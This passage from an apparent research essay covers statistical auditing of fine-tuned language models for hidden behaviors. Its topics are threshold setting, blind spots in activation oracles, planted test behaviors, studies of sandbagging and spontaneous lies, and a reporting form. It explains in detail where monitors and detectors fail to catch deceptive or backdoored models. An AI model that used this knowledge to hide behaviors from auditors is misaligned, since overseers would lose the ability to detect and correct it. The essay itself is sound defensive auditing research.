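| Default (0.5) | 11 of 19 | 70 of 192 (36.5%) | 98 of 192 (51.0%) |
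| Set on the old controls | 1 of 19 | 15 of 192 (7.8%) | 69 of 192 (35.9%) |

The stricter threshold missed nearly all attacks on Luna and still didn't achieve the low false-alarm rate it was chosen for. It flagged a smaller share of attacks (5.3%) than of harmless replies, but one detection is too few to conclude much from that difference.

Zero alerts in 192 replies doesn't prove a rate of zero. If the true rate is p and the replies are independent, the chance of seeing no alerts is (1 − p)^192. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

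p = 1 − 0.05^(1/192) ≈ 3/192 ≈ 1.6%

At that rate, the new controls should have produced about three alerts. The chance of 15 or more is below one in a million, and 69 is practically impossible.

But the eight replies to one template are probably not independent. In the extreme case where they always behave alike, there are only 24 independent observations and the bound rises to about 12%, so bad luck could explain Luna's 7.8%. It still can't plausibly explain Sol's result. With eight replies per template, Sol's 69 alerts must come from at least nine of the 24 new templates. If the old and new templates came from the same population, the chance that the nine highest-scoring of all 48 would all be new is less than 0.1%.

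An earlier run also suggests that the threshold failed because the controls changed. In that run, the old and new controls shared their templates, and a threshold set in the same way produced no alerts on the new controls or on any of 13 working attacks. Xiao changed the templates and the record formats together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Collecting thousands more replies to the old templates would have given a more precise estimate of the alert rate on those templates, which was the wrong rate to use for the new controls.

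In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in detectors that use a model's activations to recognize jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). They set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector's false-alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. With only 200 prompts, chance could have raised the rate to about 9%. The rate was lower when the researchers set the threshold on an equally small sample of real users' prompts, so the kind of prompt mattered, not just the number. Thresholds also carried over better, though not perfectly, between two collections of real users' prompts than from the curated collection to real users' prompts.

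A provider that screens customers' fine-tunes could use earlier customers' models as controls that resemble the real targets. But nobody knows for certain that those models are clean. If some have the behavior the audit looks for, their high scores push the threshold up and the audit misses more cases. Earlier customers' models also can't represent those of a new kind of customer, so the provider has to measure the false-alarm rate again as the mix of customers changes.

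### Oracles trained on a model that already has the behavior

Better controls can't help an auditor that has lost the ability to report a particular behavior. In a 2026 study, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues showed how activation oracles can lose this ability. Researchers usually train oracles on a clean model, but Fornasiere's team trained theirs on models that already had the behavior, which may be the only models available to an auditor.

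The team used versions of a small open model, OLMo-2-1B, with one of two harmless behaviors, a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. An earlier project had implanted each behavior in seven ways. They trained one oracle on an Italian-food model, one on a submarine model and one on a version with neither behavior. All three oracles then read activations from both families of models on prompts unrelated to either behavior. A language model guessed the behavior from each oracle's answers, and another judged the guess.

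The Italian-food oracle detected the preference for Italian food less often than the other two oracles did, regardless of how the target had acquired it. The submarine oracle detected that preference about as often as the clean oracle did, but did poorly on submarines. Giving the oracles the difference between the target's activations and those of their own base model didn't remove the gap. The effect also appeared with secret words on Gemma-2-9B, where each oracle did significantly worse on the target it came from. These oracles were somewhat worse on other secret words too, perhaps because all the targets conceal a secret word.

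Fornasiere and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they offer as an intuition. Split the activation for a prompt x into three parts:

a(x) = μ + q(x) + δ(x)

Here μ is the model's average activation, q(x) is what the behavior adds, and δ(x) is the part specific to the prompt. The right answers in the oracle's training depend only on δ(x), so the oracle learns to ignore anything else that is always present. If q(x) is present throughout training, the oracle learns to ignore it too, and still ignores it when reading other models.

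Oracles should therefore be most reliable for behaviors that a known fine-tuning step introduced, because there is a clean earlier version of the model. A behavior that emerged during pretraining may have no such version. People make this worse by training one oracle and reusing it for many fine-tuned versions, since a behavior in the base model could create the same blind spot in every audit.

The study covers the worst case, in which the base model shows the behavior fully. Bersia and Gaintseva offer a hint about milder cases. On a target that hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the original model gave "leaf" an average probability of 6.0%, while an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave it 1.1%. An oracle trained on a "leaf" model whose fine-tuning data was half ordinary conversation gave it 4.3%, so the blind spot seems to fade as the behavior makes up less of the base model's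 fine-tuning data.

### Why no confidence threshold catches a blind spot

A confidence threshold can remove an oracle's errors only if they come with lower confidence than its right answers. Bersia and Gaintseva's confidently wrong "leaf" oracle shows that this fails for blind spots. The table compares its average probabilities with those of two oracles that could read the word, all on a target that hides "leaf" while it gives hints:

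| Oracle's training model | Probability of its top answer | Probability of "leaf" |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 63% |
| "Moon" model | 89% | 69% |
| "Leaf" model | 86% | 28% |

The blind oracle is about as confident as the other two. A cutoff high enough to reject its typical answer would also reject the typical answer of the oracle trained on the original model, even though that oracle favors the right word far more often. In a more extreme example, the target replied only with a fixed neutral sentence such as "I understand." For the "moon" target, the "moon" oracle then gave its top answer a probability of 85% and gave "moon" almost none.

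Lowering the threshold doesn't help either, because it accepts more of the oracle's answers, which seldom include the right word. An operator with a list of candidates could check the probability of "leaf" directly, and 28% is well above zero. But to judge whether 28% is suspicious, the operator would need to know how strongly this oracle suppresses "leaf", which requires testing it on another target known to hide the same word.

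Calibrating an oracle on other secrets would lead an operator to greatly overestimate its performance on the real one. Bersia and Gaintseva's fine-tuned oracles did about twice as well on other models' words as on the word they were trained around. These results come from five words and one base model, Qwen3-8B, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

### Planting known behaviors in the audit

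An operator can test the audit by fine-tuning copies of the target to have known, harmless behaviors, then auditing them with the same tools and threshold without telling the auditor. If the audit misses most of these behaviors, an empty report on the real target is weak evidence that it has none. If the audit finds ten out of ten, its hit rate for behaviors of that kind is probably at least 74%, since an audit with a 74% hit rate would find all ten only about 5% of the time.

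This check can miss blind spots. An oracle that can't detect a behavior involving Italian food would still pass a test that plants one involving submarines. The operator should therefore also plant the suspected behavior. If an audit finds other planted behaviors of similar strength but keeps missing that one, the oracle may be blind to it, possibly because the model it was trained on already has it. Fornasiere's results suggest this use of planted behaviors but don't test it, and it works only for behaviors that someone already suspects.

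The hit rate also depends on how the operator plants a behavior. For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 models with seven training methods, including the models that Fornasiere's team used. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behavior showed it about equally often, usually to within 6 percentage points. Activation oracles still found the behavior much more easily in some models than in others. Behaviors that the researchers had worked into the model's original preference training were often harder to find than ones added afterward. Models that had learned a behavior by imitating another model's answers were generally the hardest to read. An operator who plants behaviors only by the usual quick fine-tuning will probably overestimate the hit rate. Using several methods gives a more realistic range, but a behavior that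 arose naturally could be harder to find than any planted one.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) measured such a gap for a detector that reads activations. On two Llama models, the detector almost perfectly distinguished truthful answers from lies that the researchers had instructed the model to tell. But at its fixed threshold, it flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. According to the paper, the missed lies were subtle, so they may have been hard for any detector to catch. Spontaneous lies were also rare, making up 271 of 2,979 deceptive responses for the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 for the larger one. A detector that caught every instructed lie would therefore catch 92% and 96% of all lies while missing nearly all of the spontaneous ones.

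## Setting the threshold and writing the report: a worked audit

To choose the best threshold, an operator needs to know the base rate and how much harm each kind of error does, as well as the auditor's hit rate and false-alarm rate at every threshold.

In this invented example, a provider audits 1,000 fine-tuned models, of which 20 (2%) have a hidden behavior. The auditor's evidence scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. They average 0 for clean models and 1.5 for those with the hidden behavior, so d′ is 1.5.

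With the threshold at 1, the false-alarm rate is 16% and the hit rate is 69%. The auditor catches about 14 of the 20 guilty models and accuses about 156 of the 980 clean ones, so only 8% of its accusations are true. Raising the threshold to 2.33 lowers the false-alarm rate to 1%. The auditor then catches about 4 guilty models and accuses about 10 clean ones, so 29% of its accusations are true.

Statisticians call the share of accusations that are true the *positive predictive value*, or PPV:

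PPV = π × H / (π × H + (1 − π) × F)

Here π is the base rate, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. With the threshold at 1, the PPV would be 52% if one in five models were guilty, and 0.9% if one in 500 were.

The provider can't easily learn the base rate from the audit. With the threshold at 1, it should expect about 169 flagged models if 20 are guilty and about 159 if none are. Chance typically moves the count by about 12, so the provider can infer almost nothing from the number of flags about whether any models are guilty.

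### What each error costs

Let C_false be the cost of a false accusation and C_miss the cost of a miss. If a model has the behavior with probability p, reporting it costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, and saying nothing costs p × C_miss. Reporting is cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) derives this rule and credits it to Elkan. In an example from *Classifier Calibration* (2021), false positives are four times as bad as false negatives, so p has to exceed 80%. In an audit, a miss is probably the worse error. If it is five times as bad as a false accusation, the provider should report when p exceeds 17%. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold falls to 2%.

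Correct decisions can also have value. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of someone who looks at the sky and chooses between cycling and driving to work. If it rains, driving has a positive value and cycling a negative one. C_miss should therefore be the full difference in value between catching a behavior and missing it.

The rule works only if p is calibrated. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that no other rule has a lower expected loss for someone who sees only a calibrated score. Calibration depends on the base rate. Suppose an auditor is calibrated on a test set in which half the models are guilty. On that set, a probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of the models in the real audit are guilty, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 49, or a probability of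 about 16%.

Many auditors produce a raw score instead of a probability. The operator can then apply the same rule to the likelihood ratio of the score:

LR > ((1 − π) / π) × (C_false / C_miss)

For bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a score of x is exp(d′x − d′²/2). The cost ratio then determines the best threshold:

| Cost of a miss, in false accusations | Required likelihood ratio | Threshold | Guilty models caught (of 20) | Clean models accused (of 980) | Share of accusations that are true |
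|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 16 | 226 | 6% |
| 5 | 9.8 | 2.27 | 4 | 11 | 28% |
| 1 | 49 | 3.34 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 62% |

Even with the best threshold, an audit may be worth little, depending on how much worse a miss is than a false accusation. If a miss is five times as bad, reporting nothing gives a total loss of 100 units (20 misses at 5 each). Auditing with the best threshold gives a loss of 89, only 11% less. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the same auditor's best threshold gives a loss of about 449 units, compared with 980 for accusing every model and 1,000 for accusing none.

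Operators rarely state a cost ratio. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, observes that decision makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to reveal theirs, or don't know that they have one. But anyone can work it out from the threshold they use:

C_miss / C_false = ((1 − π) / π) / LR at the threshold

In the invented audit, a threshold of 1 implies that a miss is as bad as 34 false accusations. Choosing a 1% false-alarm rate implies that a miss is only as bad as 4.6 false accusations. A provider that chose 1% because it sounded strict might not agree that wrongly accusing five customers is worse than missing one saboteur.

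### Checking before accusing

The provider can set the threshold at 1 and send the models that the auditor flags to a second check before accusing any of them. The second check catches 90% of guilty models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones.

| | Guilty models | Clean models | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the auditor | 14 | 156 | 8% |
| Still flagged after a check with independent errors | 12 | 3 | 80% |
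| Still flagged after a check with shared errors | 12 | 20 | 39% |

With an independent check, the provider finds about three times as many guilty models as it would with the 1% threshold alone, and accuses about a third as many clean ones, but it has to carry out 169 checks.

The last row shows what happens if whatever misleads the auditor also misleads the check. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the check wrongly flags about 20 of the 980 clean models. In the worst case, all 20 are among the 156 clean models that the auditor also flagged. The check's false-alarm rate would then be 13% on those 156 models, but a test on ordinary clean controls would still show 2%. The operator should therefore measure the rate on clean controls that the auditor has already flagged.

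A second language model that reads the same transcripts is likely to share the auditor's mistakes. Testing the suspected behavior on new prompts or inspecting the training data draws on different evidence, though neither guarantees independent errors. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, an innocent model's ordinary failures looked deliberate to the people who examined it, and more examples of the same failures would not have corrected that impression.

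Physicians face a similar choice between doing nothing, testing and treating. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for it. Below the "testing" threshold the physician withholds treatment, and above the "test-treatment" threshold the physician treats without further tests. The same reasoning works for an audit. If a check costs k and has a hit rate of h and a false-alarm rate of f, the provider should check a model rather than ignore it when

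p > (k + f × C_false) / (h × C_miss + f × C_false)

and accuse it without a check when

p > ((1 − f) × C_false − k) / ((1 − f) × C_false + (1 − h) × C_miss)

Suppose a miss counts as a loss of 5, a false accusation as 1, and a check as 0.2. Without the check, the provider should accuse any model with a probability of guilt above 17%. With it, the provider should ignore models below 5%, check those between 5% and 53%, and accuse without a check only above 53%. Because the check is independent and adds little loss, it makes sense to investigate on weaker evidence and require stronger evidence before accusing anyone. The provider checks about 95 models, catches 10 guilty ones, and accuses 2 clean ones. The total loss falls from 89 to 71.

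### Low and high thresholds

One argument for a low threshold is that a finding is only a lead, while a missed behavior may reach every user of the model. Doctors accept many false leads for this reason. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a center that biopsied 1,083 breast lesions in a low-suspicion category, of which about 8.8% were malignant. That is close to the rate in the invented audit, where 8% of accusations at the lower threshold were true. But a biopsy usually settles whether a lesion is malignant, whereas a model that has the behavior can still pass a test because the prompt lacked the password that triggers it.

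The most obvious objection is the time that checks take. The blue team in the sandbagging game averaged 48 person-hours on each model. At that rate, 169 checks would take about 8,100 hours, or roughly four years of work for one person. A provider with time for only 50 checks would have to raise the threshold to about 1.72, and its list would then contain about 8 guilty models and 42 clean ones.

Reviewers may also stop taking the flags seriously when 11 out of 12 are false. *Beyond detection rate* applies signal detection theory to the *vigilance decrement*, the decline in people's performance when they watch for something over a long period. If tired reviewers caught 60% of the guilty models on the list instead of 90%, they would find 8 at the low threshold instead of 12. That is still twice as many as the 1% threshold flags before any check, so fatigue weakens the case for a low threshold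 but doesn't overturn it.

False accusations also harm developers, who might lose customers or have to delay a release. It is hard for them to prove that a model has no hidden behavior. Airport screening and security watch lists also risk false accusations. The research center CREATE (2022) notes that even an accurate algorithm gives some harmless people the same scores as dangerous ones. In *Better Decisions through Science*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) argue that finding more true cases should not produce an unreasonable number of false alarms.

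Much of this disagreement goes away if the provider sets a low threshold for checking a model and a high one for accusing it, and keeps unchecked flags confidential. But a low threshold is hard to defend without a good independent check, because the 156 wrongly flagged models would remain under suspicion indefinitely.

### Setting the cutoff from clean scores

Calculating the best threshold requires a base rate, a cost ratio and scores from guilty models. An operator who has none of these can set the cutoff from clean models alone. For a false-alarm rate of α, the operator scores n clean controls and flags any target that scores higher than the k-th highest control, where

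k = α × (n + 1), rounded down

With 100 controls and an α of 1%, k is 1, so a target must score higher than every control. The false-alarm rate averages 1% but varies with which controls the operator draws. In 95% of draws, it lies between nearly zero and 3.6%. At 3.6%, the provider would accuse 35 clean models instead of the 10 expected at 1%. With 1,000 controls, k is 10 and the range narrows to between 0.5% and 1.7%. These figures assume that the controls resemble the real targets.

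Agreement rates make a precise cutoff harder to set because 20 samples allow only 21 different scores. If 2.5% of clean controls reach 17 matching answers and 0.4% reach 18, no cutoff gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%. The operator has to accept one of those two rates or draw more samples. A consensus filter that keeps an answer when eight of ten samples agree has the same limitation, and its false-alarm rate is unknown until someone runs it on clean controls.

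*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) tested a probe that used a model's activations during multi-step arithmetic to detect mistakes the researchers had planted in earlier steps. The paper compared a cutoff at the 99th percentile of clean scores with Youden's cutoff, which maximizes the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The probe's AUROC was above 0.98, and the two cutoffs nearly coincided.

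The two cutoffs would be far apart in the invented audit. Youden's cutoff lies where the likelihood ratio is 1, at a score of 0.75, and catches 77% of guilty models with a false-alarm rate of 23%. The 99th percentile is at 2.33 and catches 20% of guilty models. Youden's cutoff also implicitly weights the two kinds of error. At a base rate of 2%, it is the best choice only if a miss is as bad as 49 false accusations.

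A low false-alarm rate for one claim doesn't imply a low rate for a related claim. Goel and colleagues' probe detected the planted mistakes almost perfectly, but it could not predict whether they would make the model's final answer wrong (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53 for all five models). An alarm from this probe would be strong evidence of a planted mistake, but no evidence that the model was about to give a wrong answer. An audit report therefore has to state the exact claim that the operator tested on the controls.

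### How readers judge a fluent answer

Readers may give a finding the wrong weight even when the threshold is well chosen. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, with explanations the models had written. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct without seeing the probability the model had assigned to it.

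The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, the participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Readers trusted explanations that began with "I am not sure" least, those that began with "I am somewhat sure" more, and those that began with "I am sure" most. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the expression of confidence.

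Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's own probability, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. Both gaps narrowed, as participants' estimates were closer to the true accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

Most participants had no expertise in the question topics, and a safety researcher might be harder to persuade. But a hidden behavior is harder to judge than a trivia answer, and generative auditors write about their confabulations as fluently as they write about anything else. It seems wise to limit the finding to a short claim, keep the auditor's longer account separate, and base any wording about confidence on a measured probability.

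We can't use the auditor's stated confidence as that probability, as Torrielli and colleagues found with activation oracles. When Goel and colleagues made models state their confidence on a fixed scale, the models gave only two values and were wrong about equally often at both.

### What medical reports specify

Medical researchers have worked on similar reporting problems for decades. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test should report. It stresses that a test's hit rate and false-alarm rate vary with the setting and the patients. A study with only healthy controls may therefore mislead readers about how the test performs in a clinic.

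Several STARD items apply to AI audits. Authors should give the cutoff and say whether they chose it in advance. They should include a table of the test results against the true conditions, report confidence intervals for the accuracy figures, and say whether the people who read the test results already knew the right answer.

Another item covers how researchers handled inconclusive results. This matters for activation oracles because the Qwen3.6-27B oracle returned an empty answer in 14% of cases. Torrielli and colleagues counted these as wrong. Dropping them would have given the same oracle a higher accuracy.

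*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adapts the STARD checklist to AI systems. It adds or changes 18 items, and more than 240 people took part in its development. The checklist covers, for example, whether the condition is distributed in the test data as one would expect among the intended users' cases, and whether the system's outputs are stored and open to later inspection.

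Long checklists have had limited success. Bossuyt and colleagues report that studies covered only 1.4 more items on average after the first STARD list appeared in 2003. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of emergency ultrasound reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. A form for audit findings should probably be short, and software should fill in as much of it as possible. For example, the program that runs an auditor already has the temperature, the number of samples and the model version.

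Radiologists grade breast scans on a scale called BI-RADS, published by the American College of Radiology. Each suspicious category has a stated range for the probability of cancer, so a doctor who reads "4B" doesn't have to guess what the radiologist meant by "moderate". *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?* gives these ranges and some observed cancer rates. The breast screening study mentioned above and *Impact of Imaging Biomarkers and AI on Breast Cancer Management* give further rates, and *Are we ready to stratify BI-RADS 4 lesions* gives rates for MRI scans.

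| Category | Stated probability of cancer | Observed share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 3, probably benign | Up to 2% | 1.86% over two years |
| 4A, low suspicion | Over 2% to 10% | 8.8% in one study, 14.2% on MRI |
| 4B, moderate suspicion | Over 10% to 50% | 41.2% on MRI |
| 4C, high suspicion | Over 50% to under 95% | 77.2% on MRI |
| 5, highly suggestive of cancer | At least 95% | 81% in one large series |

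The observed rates rise from category to category, and most fall within the stated range. The exceptions are 4A on MRI, where cancer was more common than stated, and category 5, where it was less common. People could find these errors only because the categories have numeric ranges. An 81% cancer rate in category 5 would not have counted as an error if the category meant only "very suspicious".

BI-RADS also separates the assessment from the recommended action, since two patients in the same category may need different treatment. The 2025 edition adds the outcomes of category 3 findings to each practice's basic audit, so radiologists can learn how many of the lesions they judged probably benign were cancer. Operators of AI auditors could likewise follow up a sample of findings that fell below the threshold.

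### A form for one finding

A form for AI audits could combine STARD's disclosures with a graded scale like that of BI-RADS. The grades should follow from the operator's costs. With the costs used above for the two-threshold rule, they would be:

- *No action*: a probability below 5%.
- *Lead*: 5% to 53%. The operator runs a further check.
- *Probable*: above 53%. The operator informs the developer.
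- *Confirmed*: direct proof, such as training data written to produce the behavior.
- *Incomplete*: the audit could not test for the behavior.

Here is the form for an invented finding, with 95% intervals in parentheses:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a user says they are a journalist, the model leaves out safety incidents involving its developer. |
| Auditor and decoding settings | Activation oracle, version 2.1, trained on the unmodified base model. Middle layer, temperature 1, standard question 7. |
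| Samples and agreement | 20 samples. 15 made this claim, 4 made other claims and 1 was empty. Empty answers count as disagreement. |
| Threshold | At least 14 of 20, fixed before the audit using a separate set of clean models. |
| False alarms on named controls | 3 of 300 customer fine-tunes in Control Set B received any finding at this threshold: 1% (0.2% to 2.9%). |
| Hits on planted behaviors | The auditor correctly described 12 of 40 behaviors triggered by the user's identity: 30% (17% to 47%). |
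| Calibrated probability and where it was fitted | 38%, from the two rates above and an assumed base rate of 2%. Grade: lead. |
| Confirmation | On 200 new prompts, the model left out incidents in 43 of 100 answers to journalists and 9 of 100 answers to other users. The test requires a difference of 20 points. Graders did not know which user had asked. |
| Reliability of the confirmation test | 27 of 30 planted models passed, as did 1 of the 50 clean controls with the highest auditor scores. |
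| Probability after confirmation | 96%, or 64% if both false-alarm rates are at the top of their intervals. Grade: probable. |
| Recommended action | Ask the developer for the fine-tuning data and delay the release until it arrives. |
| What silence means | For behaviors triggered by the user's identity, an empty report would lower the probability from 2% to 1.4%. Behaviors triggered by a password: incomplete. |

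A reader can recalculate both probabilities. The auditor's finding has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.01, or 30. Multiplying this by prior odds of 1 to 49 gives odds of 0.61, a probability of 38%. The confirmation test has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.02, or 45, which raises the odds to about 27.6, a probability of 96%. A reader who believes only one model in 500 has such a behavior can start from odds of 1 to 499 and get 73% after both steps.

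The agreement rate is 75% but the calibrated probability is 38%, so a report that gave only the agreement rate would make the finding look about twice as likely to be true as it was before confirmation. The 38% is itself uncertain because it rests on only three false alarms. Across the interval for the false-alarm rate, it ranges from 17% to 75%.

The confirmation test is possible because the claim describes one trigger and one change in behavior. The false-alarm field counts any finding about a clean control, not just findings that make this same claim, because the auditor could have accused the model of something else and the operator would have reported that instead.

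The field on silence separates "tested and not found" from "not tested". BI-RADS makes the same distinction with its category 0. *BI-RADS v2025* (ACR, 2025) requires a radiologist who assigns category 0 to say whether the patient needs additional imaging or earlier images are needed for comparison. An auditor that needs a clean earlier version of the model but can't get one is in much the same position as a radiologist without the earlier images. It should mark its report "incomplete" and name the missing model.
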